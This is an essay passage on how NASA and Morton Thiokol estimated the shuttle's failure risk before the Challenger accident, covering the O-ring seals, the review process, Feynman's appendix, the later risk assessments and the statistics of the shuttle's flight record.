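# Organizational pressure on failure estimates: the Challenger shuttle and the judgment of AI risks

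## The shuttle's booster seals and the reviews that cleared them to fly

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in flight in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at about one in 100,000, while engineers who worked on the shuttle put it at about one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman compared the two estimates after the accident in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*.

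Challenger lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986 on mission 51-L, the 25th flight of the shuttle program. Film from five camera positions, analyzed later, showed dark smoke near a joint low on the right-hand booster rocket 0.678 seconds into the flight. By 58 seconds, hot gas was visibly leaking from that booster. The gas burned into the large external tank that held fuel for the main engines. Fuel pressure began to fall just after 72 seconds, and at about 73 seconds the vehicle broke up over the Atlantic. All seven people aboard died: five NASA astronauts and two payload specialists, who fly to look after a particular cargo or experiment. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that aerodynamic and inertial forces had done most of the destruction to the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. The orbiter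 had not exploded from inside. Its recovered wreckage had fractures from overloading and, apart from the engines, no internal burns.

President Ronald Reagan created that commission by executive order on 3 February 1986 and received its report on 9 June. It is better known as the Rogers Commission, after its chairman William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. Neil Armstrong was vice-chairman and Feynman was a member. The commission traced the accident to the seals in one joint of the right booster and found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. It also called the decision to launch flawed. The officials who made it did not know about the recent trouble with the seals or that engineers at the company that built the booster motors still opposed the launch.

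### A joint that opened when it should have closed

At launch, the orbiter was attached to the external tank, which had a solid rocket booster on either side. Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster motors, built each motor at its Utah plant as a set of steel segments filled with propellant. Crews stacked the segments at the launch site, closing three "field joints" on each booster (forward, center and aft). On Challenger, the aft field joint of the right booster failed. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly on cost, and its selection officials singled out the joint for praise. It had two seals with a test port between them, which allowed a simple leak check and, in their view, made the joint more reliable.

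The rim of one segment ends in a steel tongue, called the tang, which slides into a U-shaped channel, called the clevis, on the rim of the next segment. Two O-rings, rubber rings that run around the booster, sit in grooves in the clevis and press against the tang. The primary ring is nearer the burning propellant, and the secondary ring behind it is the backup. Farther in than both rings, an asbestos-filled putty fills the gap between the two segments' insulation.

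The seal needed pressure to work. When the motor ignited, gas pushed the putty toward the primary O-ring, compressing the air trapped in between. The compressed air drove the ring into the narrow gap between tang and clevis, sealing it. If the primary ring failed, the pressure was meant to seat the secondary ring in the same way. If everything went to plan, only air pressed on the rings. Thiokol had borrowed the layout from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. But on the Titan, the insulation of neighboring segments fitted tightly together, and the single O-ring could take the combustion pressure but wasn't intended to. The shuttle's rings were meant to take that pressure, with only putty in front of them.

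In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor and found that the steel was strong enough. But instruments at the joint showed that the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bent away from each other, although the design analysis had predicted that they would press together. The Commission later put this finding at the start of its account. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, remembered an opening of up to 52 thousandths of an inch at the primary ring. Engineers called the effect joint rotation. It matters because a squeezed ring must spring back to stay against the metal as the gap widens, and the secondary ring could lose contact altogether. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.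 Thiokol's engineers did not expect serious trouble. When Challenger flew, the two sides were still arguing over how far the joint opened.

Brian Russell, an engineering manager at Thiokol, told Marshall in August 1985 that the secondary ring, the backup, would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, less surely from then until 330 milliseconds, and with only a slight chance from 330 to 600. He also reported bench tests of how well the rubber followed moving metal. At 100°F (38°C) a ring kept contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. Cold clearly made the seal worse, but even the 2.4 seconds at 75°F was four times the 600 milliseconds covered by Russell's estimate. By this measure, the backup was doubtful on an ordinary Florida day too, once the joint had opened.

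Seals recovered after flights had two kinds of damage. In erosion, hot gas burns away O-ring material. This could happen to a ring that had already sealed, when a thin jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and struck the rubber at one point. The leak check could make such holes. Technicians pumped gas between the two rings, at 200 pounds per square inch in later flights, and some of it could break out through the putty. In blow-by, hot gas leaks past a ring that has not yet sealed. This is more alarming than erosion because gas flowing around the edge of a ring removes rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described blow-by to the Commission as a race between the ring sealing and burning up.

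According to the Commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, much less burn them. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed at a hearing that the first erosion had been a bad sign. Feynman argued that the depth of the damage could not be used to measure safety, because the seals were never meant to erode, and any erosion meant they were working in a way their designers did not understand. Erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and NASA kept flying with the same basic joint.

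### Criticality, waivers and launch constraints

NASA sorted the shuttle's components by the consequences of their failure. Failure of a Criticality 1 part could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, failure of a Criticality 2 part would end the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. An R stood for redundancy, so a 1R part endangered the vehicle only if its backup also failed. Analysts assumed the worst case when they assigned the categories. The categories did not include any estimate of how likely a failure was, so a manager could accept that a seal was Criticality 1 and still believe that the chance of losing a shuttle was one in 100,000.

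The field joint entered NASA's Critical Items List in November 1980 as 1R although, according to the entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in 1986, told investigators that he would call a joint described that way Criticality 1. Marshall had already reached the same conclusion after more tests and removed the R on 17 December 1982. The revised entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of mission, vehicle and crew. Many documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R, however, and the Commission found the old label in Marshall's problem-tracking system on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

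Removing the R put the joint in breach of a program requirement. Flight systems, with a few exceptions such as the primary structure, had to be at least fail-safe, meaning they could suffer one failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. A part that fell short of this could fly only with a waiver, which gave formal permission to fly anyway. The Critical Items List also had to include a "rationale for retention", an argument for keeping the part as it was. Howard McIntosh of Thiokol wrote the rationale for the field joint, basing it on leak and pressure tests, ground firings and the Titan's history. L. Michael Weeks at NASA headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, and the next shuttle flew a week later. Two officials said in interviews that the waiver was approved so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

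A launch constraint concerns an open problem, not a design requirement. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, any unresolved problem with a part in category 1, 1R, 2 or 2R blocked a launch until engineers had fixed it or had good enough grounds to say that it would not occur on the coming flight. Russell understood a constraint to mean no launch until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, while Mulloy thought it meant that he had to present the data at the next review and show that the earlier reasons for flying still held. Mulloy imposed a constraint in July 1985 over damage to the seals of a booster's nozzle joint, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. NASA's rules required his office to report any launch constraint to the program managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston, but it did not report this one.

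### Four levels of review

The Flight Readiness Review, the chain of meetings that certified a shuttle for flight, was supposed to bring all of these arguments together. Its levels ran from IV, for the contractors, to I, for headquarters.

| Level | Who sits there | For the boosters in January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, who certify their own hardware in writing | Morton Thiokol: Joseph Kilminster, vice president for booster programs |
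| III | NASA project managers at Marshall and Johnson; Kennedy for the launch site | Marshall: Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager |
| II | The shuttle program office at Johnson | Arnold Aldrich, program manager |
| I | NASA headquarters in Washington | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight |

Marshall added its own step, a presentation to the center's director, William Lucas. About two weeks before launch, Moore chaired the Level I review, attended by the center directors, project managers and senior contractor staff. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch and stayed in charge until the crew had left the vehicle. It met the day before launch to review open work, new problems and the weather.

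According to NASA's manuals, the first aim of the review between Levels III and I is to give reviewers enough information to judge readiness independently. For the boosters, that information came from the people whose work was under review. Thiokol made its case to Mulloy's office, and Marshall then took a single agreed position to Levels II and I. Other channels included a separate system for reporting in-flight anomalies. But Aldrich later found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its submissions to his office, so no anomaly reports on it passed from one flight to the next.

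Kilminster signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986, and the Level I review followed on 15 January. The Commission read through several inches of paper from the whole chain of reviews for that flight and found no mention of the O-ring problems. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the July constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall in a teleconference that they objected to launching in the cold, but the objection went no higher.

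### The Commission's report and Feynman's appendix

The Commission's main report is Volume I, which has 256 pages in nine chapters, according to CBS News. Feynman's paper is Appendix F in Volume II, which also contains an independent test team's report, an analysis of human factors and several reports by NASA's own investigating teams. Appendix F has one author, and its title describes the contents as personal observations.

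This affects how much weight to give the two estimates. Both appear in Appendix F, not in the Commission's chapters on the history of the joint and on NASA's safety program, where a reader would most expect them. Appendix F also contains Feynman's charge that NASA's management "exaggerates the reliability of its product, to the point of fantasy." The Commission criticized NASA's management severely too, but not in those terms. It wrote that Moore, the most senior official in the review chain, had been misled, though not intentionally deceived. The account of the joint, the change of category, the constraint and the reviews is the Commission's own, and it rests on NASA and Thiokol documents and on testimony.

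Feynman and the Commission shared one argument. At a hearing in April 1986, Feynman compared repeatedly flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette. The Commission included the comparison in its findings to support its conclusion that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time." Feynman made the same argument in Appendix F. The Commission's findings do not similarly support the failure estimates of one in 100 and one in 100,000, which depend on what engineers and managers told Feynman or had put in writing.

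## Where the estimates of one in 100 and one in 100,000 came from

Both figures appeared in a dispute over whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges that ground controllers could set off if it was falling toward a city. Feynman (1987) described the dispute in a lecture printed in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*. Senior NASA officials put the chance of failure at one in 100,000 and wanted no charges because they considered the shuttle so safe. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to make the decision. He put the danger at about one in 100 and thought that was enough to justify the charges.

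### A count of rocket failures

Ullian worked from the record of earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, in which he found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. In Appendix F, Feynman suggested that 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets, because the count included rockets on their first few flights, when engineers are still finding and fixing design errors. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might get the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the day.

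Only the 1 in 25 comes from counting failures; the other figures are judgments about how much better than average a shuttle booster might be. All of them apply to a single rocket, and the shuttle flew with two, so Feynman doubled the rate. If each booster fails once in 100 flights, a shuttle suffers a booster failure about once in 50. Even if nothing else ever went wrong, each booster could fail no more than once in 200 flights for the whole vehicle to reach one in 100. One in 100 was therefore a fairly hopeful figure for the shuttle. In his conclusions Feynman wrote only that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent" and that it was difficult to be more accurate.

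### Engineering judgment in place of numbers

The origin of one in 100,000 is less clear. NASA planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter spacecraft that carried plutonium to generate electricity. A launch accident could have scattered the plutonium, and a presidential directive required the President or his science office to examine the safety of any such launch. A panel from NASA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense had to quantify the risk. Johnson Space Center wrote NASA's analysis, dated 15 February 1985.

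"Space Shuttle Data for Planetary Mission RTG Safety Analysis" shows reluctance to give a failure rate. Feynman quoted its statement that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The paper explains that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment, while uncrewed programs used numerical probabilities. Feynman found it inconsistent to refuse to estimate reliability from the history of other rockets, but justify the refusal by the history of success in crewed flight. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the managers' judgment differed so much from the engineers'.

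NASA had a respectable argument. Feynman conceded that nobody can confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with an affordable number of flights. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), the Johnson paper said NASA had kept probability numbers out of the shuttle's design because the testing required was impractical. It added that standard failure rates had proved pessimistic for crewed spacecraft, because contractors worked under stricter safety and quality rules. Feynman replied that a much higher failure rate would produce near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and that NASA had already seen some.

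The analysis still gave a probability level to each possible failure listed in a set of worksheets. A fracture in the case or case joints of a booster motor, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, got level 2. A separate table defined level 2 as 1 chance in 100,000 and called it "remote", meaning so unlikely that one could assume it would not happen.

That figure is for one kind of booster failure. The chance of losing a shuttle is roughly the sum of the chances of all the ways of losing it, so it has to be larger than the figure for any one of them. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes small, tightly restricted risk studies from before the accident, in which NASA required the analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis.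 Even with that input, the analysts estimated a higher risk for the shuttle as a whole, one loss in several thousand flights.

NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, still gave the low figure after the accident, at a House committee hearing on Galileo's power source on 4 March 1986. He said 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic and the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective." He was giving the same number as both the target and the actual risk. He explained that NASA had estimated the probabilities by judgment when reviewing the design, because it did not feel it had the statistics.

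The target dated from 1969, when a NASA task group wrote that the shuttle should, if possible, be as safe for its crew and passengers as a commercial jet. By the first launch in April 1981, NASA was telling the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986) noted that critics objected to the word because it wrongly suggested that shuttle flights were as routine as an airline's.

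Officials gave Ullian, and later Congress, a figure of one in 100,000 for the whole shuttle, but none of these accounts contains a calculation that produces it. Paté-Cornell and Dillon wrote that people at NASA often casually quoted probabilities such as 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, sometimes for a subsystem and sometimes for an entire mission, to express confidence. That is probably the best description of management's figure, though it doesn't settle whether the managers believed it.

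### Four estimates for the main engines

Feynman also wanted to know whether engineers and managers disagreed only about the boosters, so he looked at the orbiter's three liquid-fuel main engines. Appendix F has four estimates of the chance that they would fail on a flight.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
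| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from the engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in roughly 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of the failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing faults. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in that time means a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Having three engines raises the risk, but some failures would affect only one engine, and the shuttle could abort a mission on the other two. Without calculating how these factors balanced, Feynman concluded that unknown faults alone made it unjustified to guess a risk lower than 1 in 500 for the mission,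 and that known but unsolved faults added to that risk.

The engine figures only partly fit Feynman's division between engineers and managers. Rocketdyne's engineers gave a chance of failure about 33 times smaller than Marshall's engineers did but only ten times larger than management's, so in ratio terms they were closer to the managers. They knew the engine best and also had the most reason to think well of it, and we can't tell from four numbers which mattered more. Ullian, who supplied the booster count, was a safety officer who had to plan for the booster's failure, not one of its designers. In the shuttle's computer systems, Feynman found that engineers and managers communicated well and kept to their standards. Dividing the people involved into engineers and managers therefore oversimplifies, although NASA's management did give the lowest figure in both disputes.

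The 1987 lecture gives the clearest example of people with the same information disagreeing. At Marshall, Feynman had asked to talk to engineers with no managers present, but the next morning engineers and managers were both waiting for him with a thick book of slides. Two hours into the briefing, he asked whether the two groups disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a manager, said they did not, since he had trained as an engineer himself. Feynman handed out paper and asked everyone to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the engines.

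The three engineers all wrote something close to one in 200. Lovingood wrote that the chance of failure could not be quantified and listed the studies, checks and experience that determined reliability. When Feynman pressed him for his level of confidence, he first said 100 percent, then 100 percent minus a tiny amount, which he finally put at one in 100,000.

The poll covered four people, and Feynman retold it in a lecture. The engineers' figure also differs from the 1 in 300 that Appendix F gives for Marshall, but that difference is far smaller than the gap between the engineers' figure and Lovingood's. Lovingood's first answer matched NASA's stated policy of relying on judgment instead of numbers, and he gave a number only when Feynman insisted.

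### Why NASA had stopped calculating

That policy dated from the Apollo program. NASA had hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back safely, and the answer was below 5 percent. Haggai Cohen, Apollo's deputy chief engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that the NASA Administrator thought the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and that he disbanded the effort. From then on, Cohen said, NASA deliberately stayed away from numerical risk assessment. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, did not regret the decision. "Statistics don't count for anything," he said. He believed that careful design reduced risk, and that tests gave only a snapshot under particular conditions.

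Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, described a second gloomy forecast. Apollo's planners calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. Three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in 1967, but no Apollo astronaut died in space. Jones argued that the forecasts had made people at every level work obsessively on safety, and that NASA then took the resulting success as proof that the forecasts had been unreasonable.

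The pessimistic estimates were probably unreasonable as calculations, whatever their effect on the workforce. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explained that the analysts had dealt with uncertainty by using deliberately high failure rates for each subsystem. The exaggeration compounds when a mission needs every subsystem to work. Suppose there are 100 subsystems and each really fails once in 1,000 missions. The mission succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If an analyst cautiously enters 1 in 100 for each subsystem, the calculated success rate is about 37 percent. NASA had good reason to distrust the results, but it also abandoned the method.

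For the shuttle, engineers therefore relied on the criticality categories, and they calculated a probability mainly when they had to justify keeping a part that had no backup. This also determined which records NASA kept. For instance, it did not routinely log the running time of shuttle components, although the Johnson authors admitted that one could estimate it fairly accurately. IEEE Spectrum called this a Catch-22, since NASA lacked the data for risk calculations because it had never believed in them. After the accident, a review published by the National Academies rejected the contrast between judgment and numbers altogether. It argued that engineering confidence means measuring a risk and then reducing it, and that confidence without measurement is only a good feeling.

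### Two outside studies of the boosters

NASA had to obtain numbers anyway because Galileo would carry plutonium. The J. H. Wiggins Company of California published the first study in three volumes between 1979 and 1982. The study reported that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided not to use those rates, arguing that some of the motors in the record were 10 to 20 years old. It told Wiggins to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each shuttle booster. It then added a second value of 1 in 10,000 because, it said, NASA had improved the design and manufacture of the shuttle's motors so that they could carry people. From these values, Wiggins estimated the chance of losing a shuttle during launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

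The committee had a point about old motors. Feynman also allowed for design errors in new rockets, but this only halved his estimated failure rate, and he thought special care with parts and inspection might halve it again. The committee's first step divided the rate by between 17 and 29, and its second divided it by another ten. The committee gave reasons for lowering the rate but did not explain why it lowered it by these amounts.

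Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier made this criticism in 1983, in a study by Teledyne Energy Systems for the Air Force. They wrote that Wiggins had presented launch data from several missile programs and then disregarded it, assigning arbitrary risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". They reanalyzed the data and concluded that the boosters' record suggested a failure rate of around one in 100. Jones treats the committee's decision as plain distortion by NASA. Weatherwax and Colglazier were inferring the sponsor's role, as the word "apparently" shows, but the Wiggins study itself records that the committee chose the numbers.

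Outside analysts had therefore given the government a written estimate of about one in 100 nearly three years before Challenger. Two years after that estimate, Johnson's analysis put the chance of a fracture in the booster case or its joints at 1 in 100,000.

### What later calculations made of the early flights

After the accident, NASA slowly returned to numerical risk estimates, despite resistance. George Rodney, its safety chief, told IEEE Spectrum that for every enthusiast for probabilistic risk assessment at NASA, he could find ten people who thought it was oversold. The method breaks a vehicle into parts and traces the combinations of failures that would destroy it. The probability of one accident sequence is the chance of the first failure multiplied by the chance that each safeguard then fails. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences gives the probability of losing the vehicle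 on a flight. This works, at least roughly, even for a vehicle that has never crashed, because its parts have their own track records.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon described what analysts could learn from the method but not from a list of critical parts. Two trial studies showed that a few items accounted for most of the risk, and that parts below Criticality 1 could contribute up to 30 percent of it. Another study attributed about 10 percent of the shuttle's risk to the tiles that shielded the orbiter from heat, and 85 percent of that share to 15 percent of the tiles. One tile had already failed after debris, probably insulation from the external tank, hit it. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven were lost after tank insulation broke a panel on the leading edge of the wing.

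Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, called NASA's risk model a living model because its analysts kept revising it. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the then-current version, which included 30 years of flight experience, to calculate what the risk had been at important points since the first launch. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared her results with the forecasts that analysts had made at the time.

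| Estimate | Chance of loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Shuttle and payload during launch |
| Weatherwax and Colglazier, 1983 | about 1 in 100 | Booster failure; Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 35 for loss of crew |
| Second Galileo study, 1988 | 1 in 78 | Shuttle from launch to release of the payload |
| First attempt at a full assessment, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | All phases of a mission |
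| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | Loss of crew |
| Later full assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | Loss of crew |
| Hamlin's look back, first flight | 1 in 12 | Loss of crew and vehicle |
| Hamlin's look back, just before Challenger's last flight | about 1 in 10 | Loss of crew and vehicle |

If Hamlin's results are right, the engineers who said one in 100 understated the risk by a factor of ten, and the managers by a factor of 10,000. She also found that the risk had barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. Years later, to comply with an environmental directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris then struck the orbiter, which raised the risk by about 80 percent.

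The retrospective estimates have a weakness, because the analysts already knew about both accidents, which is bound to push up the estimates for earlier flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reposted a Florida Today report on an early version of the study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates NASA should have expected two or three losses by the 25th flight, and it had one. The chance of one loss or none would have been about one in four, so the record neither contradicts nor confirms such a high risk.

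John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". He was partly right. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the real risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. An honest calculation in 1985 might therefore have arrived at about 1 in 50, a fifth of the risk they estimated but 2,000 times management's figure. The gap between the predicted and real risk also includes dangers that people knew about and underrated. Benjamin and colleagues excluded the booster failure from the predictable risk, although engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had been writing about the seals for years.

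### Why an average is not the risk of one launch

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights, or 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The rate depends heavily on when one stops counting. It was 1 in 25 right after Challenger, and The New York Times (2005) gave it as 2 in 113, or 1 in 57, before flights resumed after Columbia. The final rate is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but it combines flights with the old booster joint and flights with the redesigned one. If the risk was about 1 in 10 in the early years and 1 in 90 at the end, as NASA's analysts later thought, then 1 in 68 understates the early risk and overstates the later one.

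Averages also hide differences in risk between flights of the same design. In a hypothetical set of 25 launches with identical boosters, 24 take place in mild weather and each carry a risk of 1 in 100, while one takes place in severe cold and carries a risk of 1 in 2. The average risk across all 25 is about 1 in 34. A manager who relied on that average for the cold launch would underestimate its risk by a factor of about 17.

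Challenger's last launch was such an exception. The temperature was about 29°F (−2°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), so no previous flight had tested the seals in comparable conditions. Ullian's count of 2,900 rockets could not give the risk for that morning. Johnson's probability table could not give it either, because it had a single level for a joint fracture regardless of the weather.

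## What 24 successful flights could and could not prove

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle. Officials treated this record as evidence of safety. Feynman found that in readiness reviews they often accepted a risk because earlier flights had returned safely despite it. The 24 successes were some evidence of safety, and a simple probability calculation shows how much.

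### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in a loss, and one flight's result does not affect the next. The chance of surviving one flight is then 1 − p, and the chance of surviving 24 in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. That is about 79 percent if p was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 99.98 percent if p was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, so a clean record was likely either way.

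Statisticians compare two estimates by dividing the probability of the observed result under one by its probability under the other. For the 24 successful flights, that is 99.98 percent divided by 78.6 percent, or a ratio of 1.27 in favor of management's estimate. Anyone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible before the first launch should have given management's a 56 percent chance of being right after the 24th, and the other 44 percent. The record therefore favored management's estimate, but only very slightly, considering that the two differ by a factor of 1,000.

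By convention, a result counts as surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. If p is the risk of failure per flight, the chance of 24 straight successes is (1 − p)²⁴, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.117. The record was therefore compatible with a risk of up to 11.7 percent per flight, or more than 1 in 9. (A common shortcut, three divided by the number of flights, gives 12.5 percent.) Feynman used a looser rule, that after a string of perfect flights the risk is probably below one divided by their number. That gives 1 in 24, but at that risk NASA would still have had a 36 percent chance of completing all 24 flights without a failure.

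Feynman pointed out that at management's figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Supporting that figure by the same 5 percent convention would take about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches, and NASA flew only nine missions in 1985. The engineers could not have confirmed their estimate this way either. Showing that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100 takes about 300 flights without a loss, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in total.

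A loss is much more informative. The last column of this table gives the chance of 24 successes followed by a loss on the 25th flight, which is what happened.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of 24 successes, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1.3% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 10 | 8.0% | 0.80% |
| 1 in 25 | 37.5% | 1.50% |
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.6% | 0.10% |
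| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

After Challenger, the record of 24 successes and one loss was nearly 800 times as likely under a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as under management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had started out 1,000 to 1 in favor of management's figure would have ended up roughly undecided between the two. But the record is almost no help in deciding whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The higher risk makes the 24 successes less likely and the loss more likely, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

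All of this assumes that the risk stayed the same from flight to flight, which it probably did not. For the first nine flights, technicians checked nearly all of the field joints for leaks at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch. From February 1984 they used 200, which blew more holes in the putty. *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Rogers Commission's chapter on the joint, reported field-joint damage on only one of the first nine flights and on over half of the later ones, though its own table gives six of 15. In the nozzle joints, where the pressure went up in two steps, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then to 88. If the higher pressure changed the risk, only 15 of the 24 successes are evidence about the shuttle NASA was flying in 1986, and the upper limit on the risk rises from 11.7 percent to 18.

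### What damaged seals added to the count

A count of losses doesn't distinguish a flight with perfect seals from one with burned seals. NASA had much more information, because it recovered the boosters from the sea after every flight except the fourth, and technicians took the joints apart. On 14 of those 23 flights, the primary O-ring in at least one field or nozzle joint had erosion, blow-by or signs of heat.

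A loss through the seals would usually take several steps. Hot gas reaches the primary ring and erodes it, some of the gas gets past and attacks the secondary ring, and the secondary ring fails. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), counts how often each step had happened before Challenger's last launch. It gives 24 eroded primary rings in the field and nozzle joints, including rings that had only been heated. Gas had also blown past seven of them. In two of those seven joints, one a field joint and one a nozzle joint, the heat had reached the secondary ring, but both secondary rings held.

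Hot gas had reached the secondary ring, the last barrier, twice, and the ring had worked both times. By the same arithmetic as before, two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The committee said that nothing like 1,000 successes without a failure supported the claim that the secondary ring would work.

NASA could have used these counts to test management's figure without 300,000 flights. Heat reached a secondary ring on two of 23 flights, or about one in 12. If that rate continued, a total risk of 1 in 100,000 would require the secondary ring to fail no more than about once in 8,700 such cases. For a total risk of 1 in 100, it could fail about once in nine. NASA had noted in its own Critical Items List that the secondary ring in a field joint might not seal once the joint had opened, so a failure rate as low as one in 8,700 was hard to believe.

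One can reasonably argue that a ring that loses some rubber and still seals has shown that it can tolerate damage, and by January 1986 there were many such rings. But erosion was also a warning of worse damage. In the field joints, gas had blown past two of the seven eroded primary rings and only two of the other 131, so a joint with an eroded primary ring was about 19 times as likely as one without to have blow-by, which is more dangerous. The National Research Council took this as a hint that erosion might help to cause blow-by. Blow-by could just as well cause erosion, since gas flowing past a ring burns it, or some third condition could cause both.

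Engineers call events like these accident precursors. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes a method for estimating risk from them, with the shuttle's heat-shield tiles as an example.

### "A safety factor of three"

Officials had a numerical argument for flying with eroded seals. On mission 51-C in January 1985, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the center of the ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when testers cut all the way to its center, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

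Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". He imagined engineers building a bridge to carry three times its expected load without any beam bending permanently, cracking or breaking. The extra strength allows for unexpected loads and hidden flaws in the material. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode either, so erosion through a third of the radius did not mean they had a safety factor of three.

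This is plainly right about what a safety factor is. But the cutting experiment did usefully show that a ring could lose a fair amount of rubber and still hold pressure. That would have been a real margin if something had limited how deep the erosion could go. Thiokol believed it had calculated such a limit, which can be checked against the recorded depths.

| Depth | What it was |
|---|---|
| 0.053 inch (1.3 mm) | Deepest erosion found in a field joint, on the second flight |
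| 0.090 inch (2.3 mm) | Thiokol's calculated maximum |
| 0.095 inch (2.4 mm) | Simulated erosion at which a ring still sealed in an early laboratory test |
| 0.125 inch (3.2 mm) | Erosion at which a ring still sealed in later tests with hot gas |
| 0.15 inch (3.8 mm) | Erosion at which a ring failed to seal in experiments |
| 0.171 inch (4.3 mm) | Erosion found in a nozzle joint after mission 51-B, in April 1985 |

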